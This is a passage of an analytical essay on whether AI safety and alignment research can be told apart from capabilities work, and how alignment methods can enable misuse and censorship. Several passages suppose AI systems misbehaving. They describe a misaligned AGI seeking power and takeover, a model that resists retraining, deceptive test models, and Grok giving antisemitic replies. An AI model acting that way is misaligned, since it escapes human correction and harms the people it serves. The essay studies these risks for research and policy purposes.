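The distinction between safety and capabilities research is useful even without a precise boundary, because some cases are fairly clear. Building a larger model to top the leaderboards is capabilities research by almost any of the criteria, and developing a defence against attacks that stay effective as models improve is mostly safety research. A funder who can tell such cases apart can do some good, even if the classification of research on human feedback remains disputed.

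Many decisions also need less precision than the disputes suggest. The filter and the training method add the same amount of safety, so anyone who thinks capabilities add any risk should prefer the filter, whatever the exact value of λ. The filter lowers risk if λ is below 3, while the training method does so only if λ is below 0.75, so a funder who knows only that λ is between 1 and 2 can support the filter and reject the training method. Vagueness matters more when the numbers are close or when people disagree about whether λ is positive.

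A vague distinction between safety and capabilities research also does more damage in law than in grantmaking. A charity that misjudges a borderline project wastes a grant, but if a law forbids one of the two kinds of research, a researcher who misjudges a project may go to prison.

### A ban that looks at the system

The main prohibition in a bill before the US Congress would avoid classifying research. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system would also count if someone could easily modify it to reach human performance. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20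 years in prison. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Critics think this is too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

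The definitions concern what a system can do, so a researcher's good intentions would not exempt her system. If she trains a small model to lie so that she can test a lie detector on it, she has built a system that can deceive people, even though both her aim and the property she studies concern safety. The clause about easy modification could affect methods research too. If somebody publishes a simple training recipe that raises an existing model to human level, a company that owns the model might then possess a forbidden system without having changed it. The recipe would have the same effect whether it came from a safety laboratory or a competitor.

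The sponsors' summary doesn't mention an exemption for safety research, though a one-page summary could easily omit one that is in the bill. It does say the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, so somebody would presumably be allowed to work on dangerous systems. To decide who, legislators or officials would have to separate safety research from other research. The aim of the research would be the easiest criterion to write into a statute, but also the easiest for a company to claim to meet.

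## Whether alignment methods are neutral tools

Even if officials could identify safety research perfectly, much of its output would still be methods that other people can use for their own purposes. This is clearest in alignment, where researchers often leave the choice of goals to someone else. Purpose neutrality therefore reappears in a field that people joined because they worried about consequences.

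### Leaving the goals to others

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly separated what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. The goal comes from a user's feedback on the system's behaviour, which a second model, the reward model, uses to learn to predict what the user wants. Training then teaches the system how to achieve that goal by pushing it towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. They set aside the questions of whose preferences to use and how to weigh one person's against another's, which they called the "preference payload". They claimed that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided somebody supplied enough feedback.

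The view that alignment methods are neutral tools applies the premise of generality to moral values. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* sets aside the question of whom AI systems should be aligned with, though it calls such problems important. The company also wants every developer of highly advanced AI to use the best alignment techniques, a goal that is easiest to justify if those techniques do good almost regardless of who uses them.

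*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers have concentrated on the technical side of alignment, and that separating it from the choice of values hides how the two interact. Researchers may still leave the choice of values out of a paper to limit its scope, without dismissing the question.

Steering works for very different values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested prompts that told language models to embrace or reject 32 values to varying degrees. Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5 shifted a lot in both directions, including away from benevolence. Claude-4 and Phi-4 were harder to shift, especially towards rejecting a value, so even a nearly neutral method can favour some values when it is used on certain models.

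### When the technique limits the values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the idea behind this division of labour the "simple thesis": researchers can solve the technical problem first and choose which values to add later. He doubts it because reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over time. Utilitarianism has the same structure, since it tells people to produce as much happiness as possible. Some other moral theories instead ask only that everyone have enough, and some give people rights that others may not violate even for a greater total benefit.

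Suppose a medical assistant earns one point for each patient it helps and loses ten for each confidence it breaks. It will break a confidence whenever doing so helps more than ten patients. If the penalty is 1,000, it will still break one to help more than 1,000 patients. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would also rule out any action with the slightest chance of revealing a secret, leaving the assistant able to do almost nothing. Gabriel mentions a more promising approach, which trains the system to maximise reward within fixed constraints. But programmers have to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the system tends to respect them only approximately.

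Mathematicians can prove some limits of this kind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the current situation and not on what happened earlier. They proved that such rewards can express many tasks but not all. A simple case shows why. A delivery robot passes through two rooms again and again and can keep left or right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, but wants it to use the same side in both rooms, so that people know where to walk. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. If both acceptable routes are to earn the highest possible total, M, then

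L₁ + L₂ = R₁ + R₂ = M

The two unacceptable routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Their sum is 2M and neither can exceed M, so each equals M. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the consistent routes. Its owner can fix this by letting the reward depend on which side the robot used in the previous room, but she has to know before training that consistency matters. Under the simple thesis, she could have decided that later. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that the standard form of reward can express almost none of the tasks in some classes, including those that require balancing several objectives or avoiding risk.

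Training from human feedback can also favour some values over others when people disagree. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine asking five people for their favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The standard technique in effect gives a colour one point each time someone ranks it above another. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two, so the model learns to answer red, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green as an option, blue would have won by three points to two.

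A proposed alternative would always answer blue here and would vary its answers when no option beats all the others. But someone who values compromise over majority rule might choose red, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The outcome also depends on how the data is collected. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard technique does follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison. A developer who picks a technique because it is popular may therefore have chosen between compromise and majority rule before loading anyone's values.

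Gabriel concludes that the methods researchers use may influence which values they can encode, and he keeps the simple thesis as a goal that designers should consciously work towards. Progress since 2020 has weakened part of his case. He thought that Kantian ethics, for example, would require a system to understand what a reason is, which was beyond most systems then. Language models can now discuss reasons and follow long written principles. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have, plays a crucial role in training.

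A company with other values could write a different document. Gabriel wanted this openness because people disagree about morality, and a technology for everyone should be compatible with many views. But a method that works with almost any values will also work with a dictator's.

### Critch's argument for a social model

Researchers who want to help humanity may look for a field whose results are certain to help, so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no such field exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

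1. People can misuse any technical advance in AI safety or alignment.
2. Whether an advance makes people safer therefore depends on who gets it and what they do with it.
3. Advances in alignment also nearly always speed up AI development.
4. Faster development can make people more safe or less safe, depending on the circumstances.
5. So researchers can't tell whether their work helps without a model of the society that will use it.

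Critch illustrates the first premise with the example of obedience. An AI system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build a dangerous system. A truthful system will answer that user's questions accurately, and interpretability tools help developers build the next model faster.

The third premise rests on commercial incentives. Companies can sell a system sooner if it does what customers want, and their own programmers can use it to build more tools. Partial success could be more dangerous than failure because, according to the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, there is little reason to deploy a badly aligned system but a strong temptation to deploy one that is useful and still not trustworthy.

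Given the fourth premise, faster development is not necessarily harmful. If very powerful AI arrives late, it may suddenly be able to exploit an enormous stock of computers, whereas an earlier arrival would mean fewer computers and perhaps more time to adapt.

The argument is convincing against someone who thinks alignment research is bound to help, but less so against someone who thinks it helps on average, because the possibility of misuse doesn't show whether the harm outweighs the good. A researcher might believe that AI escaping human control is a much greater danger than AI obeying the wrong people, and work on obedience without studying every government that could use it. But her belief is already a rough model of society, and she would have reason to change her mind if one government gained control of most of the strongest systems. Critch wants researchers to make such models explicit,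 though he admits he has no simple recipe for doing so. Roger Grosse's worry that technical researchers make poor social forecasters therefore applies here too.

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that many public institutions depend on paperwork being tedious. Suppose an office can read 200 objections to planning applications a week, and AI systems help 5,000 people write one each. Every system has done what its user wanted and every objection may be sincere, but the office can no longer do its job. Checking only whether each system was aligned with its user would not have revealed this problem in advance.

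### Better control and worse misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) apply the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI whose goals differ from its designers' goals may try to take power, since power is useful for almost any goal. But if it faithfully pursues its operators' goals, they may use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't use a system to carry out a long plan unless he can direct it, and alignment research might give him that control. An alignment technique could do so without making the model generally more capable, so a researcher who measured only the technique's capability externalities would miss the danger.

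The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that this danger follows from the meaning of "alignment", because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think a definition can settle the matter. Developers might align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally rather than those of a small group. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough to help someone else seize it.

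Alignment can also be static, matching someone's goals at one moment, or dynamic, keeping up as those goals change. If a president decided in June to cancel an election, a system statically aligned with his goals in January might be of little use to him, but a dynamically aligned one would help. Static alignment therefore leaves less room for misuse, but it can more easily turn into misalignment.

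Since the definition leaves all this open, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say the trade-off is an empirical matter that depends on what particular techniques do, who can use them and how society controls those people. They think two kinds of technique probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One is representation engineering, in which developers alter a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait such as honesty. They could use the same method to weaken that trait. The other is learning from feedback, which includes training from human feedback and constitutional AI, where a model supplies the feedback. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could make it easier to "train pernicious systems".

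Who can misuse a technique depends on who has the necessary access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to get around its safeguards with prompts, but learning from feedback requires permission to retrain the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. A company that publishes its model's parameters gives everyone all three kinds of access. A company that keeps them secret leaves the power to retrain the model and alter its internals with a few people, which is a danger in itself.

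Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, because it makes behaviour stable without determining what that behaviour will be. They also recommend AI control and what they call worst-case AI safety, which is research into ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's behaviour.

Calling the matter empirical is sensible, but their evidence is mainly reasoning about how the techniques work. They don't measure how much any technique changes either risk, and they describe their conclusions as necessarily speculative.

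### Alignment methods in the hands of censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, are concerned with models that people already use. In their paper, which they presented at ICML, they call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". A developer who can train a model to withhold instructions for making bombs can train it in the same way to withhold historical facts. They divide the methods into three families:

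| Family | What it requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before training | The whole training process and enormous computing power | Fundamental, since the model never learns the material |
| Alignment after pretraining | The model's parameters and a moderate to large amount of computing power | Lasting, but further training can undo it |
| Control while the model is running, through hidden instructions and filters | Access to the running system and little computing power | Superficial and easy to change |

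People often disagree about where moderation ends and censorship begins. Ball and Hackemann therefore restrict "misuse" to clearer cases, in which someone violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people's private interests at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

They find evidence that all three families are in use. Chinese rules from 2023 require generated content to fit "socialist core values", and companies use keyword lists to remove unwelcome material from training data. The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese chatbot replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

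Their main example from a private company is Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. After he publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, Grok began promoting his political views, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. A new instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic replies.

These cases show that people use such methods to control information, but not how much alignment research helped them. Censors used lists of forbidden words long before there were language models. The Grok case suggests a closer connection. Its hidden instructions were in ordinary language, but models obey such instructions in large part because they are trained from human feedback. Another of Ball and Hackemann's examples is weaker. Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, which the paper attributes to the Chinese government's influence on the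 available text. This is good evidence that censorship spreads through training data, but nobody had to apply an alignment method to those models to produce the censored answers.

Governments also have other options, such as banning foreign models. Measuring how much alignment research adds to censors' control over models would require comparing how well they can control them with older and newer techniques.

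Robustness looks much less safe when a model is censored. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favor robustness partly because it could stop users from tricking a model into helping with an attack. But more robust safeguards would also stop a user from tricking a censored model into describing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that such tricks help safeguard freedom, like the software people use to get around internet blocks. They don't adopt this view, since criminals use the same tricks. Whether robustness reduces misuse therefore depends on whether the person misusing the model is a user or its owner.

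Ball and Hackemann propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Oversight.** Companies would disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. Researchers would also build tests for political bias and suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation.
- **Competition.** Users would have several models to choose from, made by different companies in different countries.
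- **Awareness.** Schools would teach people to recognise manipulation, and alignment researchers would write more seriously about the risks of their work.

Disclosure helps little when the government that would enforce it is the censor, as Ball and Hackemann recognise, so the outside tests are probably the most useful part of their plan. These tests are also dual-use, because a censor could run them to find out what its model still reveals. Competition can't do much for people whose government blocks the alternatives.

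### Why neither paper wants alignment research to stop

Unaligned systems harm people too. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of people who died by suicide after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, and they expect criminals to exploit models that lack safeguards. They also think alignment will matter more as systems act with less supervision. If the research stopped, the censors would still have their existing methods, but everyone else would go without better protection.

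A method that people can misuse may still do more good than harm. Suppose that without a certain technique there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse, and that the two can't both happen. If the technique changes these chances to 4% and 5%, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%, even though misuse becomes more than twice as likely. If the chance of misuse rises to 10% instead, the total risk rises to 14%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this kind of reasoning, but nobody knows the real figures.

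Law and access rules can lower the second figure without anyone giving up the technique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes testing whether a model can cause harm and, if so, securing it against theft and restricting how people can use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on who is buying computing power, because these could reduce the risks of misuse and takeover together. However, access rules mostly protect a company from its customers and from thieves, and do much less to protect the public from the company or from a government that can give it orders. Ball and Hackemann note that European law forbids some forms of manipulation, but that the First Amendment might protect an American company that slants its own model.

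Developers can also try to train a model to resist them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the instruction in Claude's constitution to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This could stop a rogue employee who makes an improper request. It would help less against a company that rewrote the constitution and trained the next model on the new version. A model that resisted retraining would address that weakness, but would be harder to correct if it had learned the wrong values.

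### What alignment papers should disclose

Both papers recommend that alignment researchers write about misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its technique makes it more likely that irresponsible or malicious people will misuse AI dangerously. Ball and Hackemann instead ask for sincere and thorough reflection. They object to ICML's stock sentence because it makes superficial answers easier, and they cite the disappointing record of impact statements at NeurIPS. Compared with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, they say more about why researchers write poor statements and less about what a good one should contain.

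*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a paper on training from feedback, acknowledges in its ethics section that alignment research has dual uses and could lower the barriers to building more capable models that people might misuse. This is better than the stock sentence, but it would be true in almost any alignment paper. It also doesn't mention the danger that most worries Ball and Hackemann, greater control over what a model tells people.

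Their table of methods could supply the missing detail. An author who has found a more efficient way to make a model more honest could report what access the method requires, how much computing power it takes, whether it can make a model less honest equally well, and how easily someone else can undo it. She could test most of this in experiments she is already running. The requirement would still not cover techniques that companies develop and never publish.
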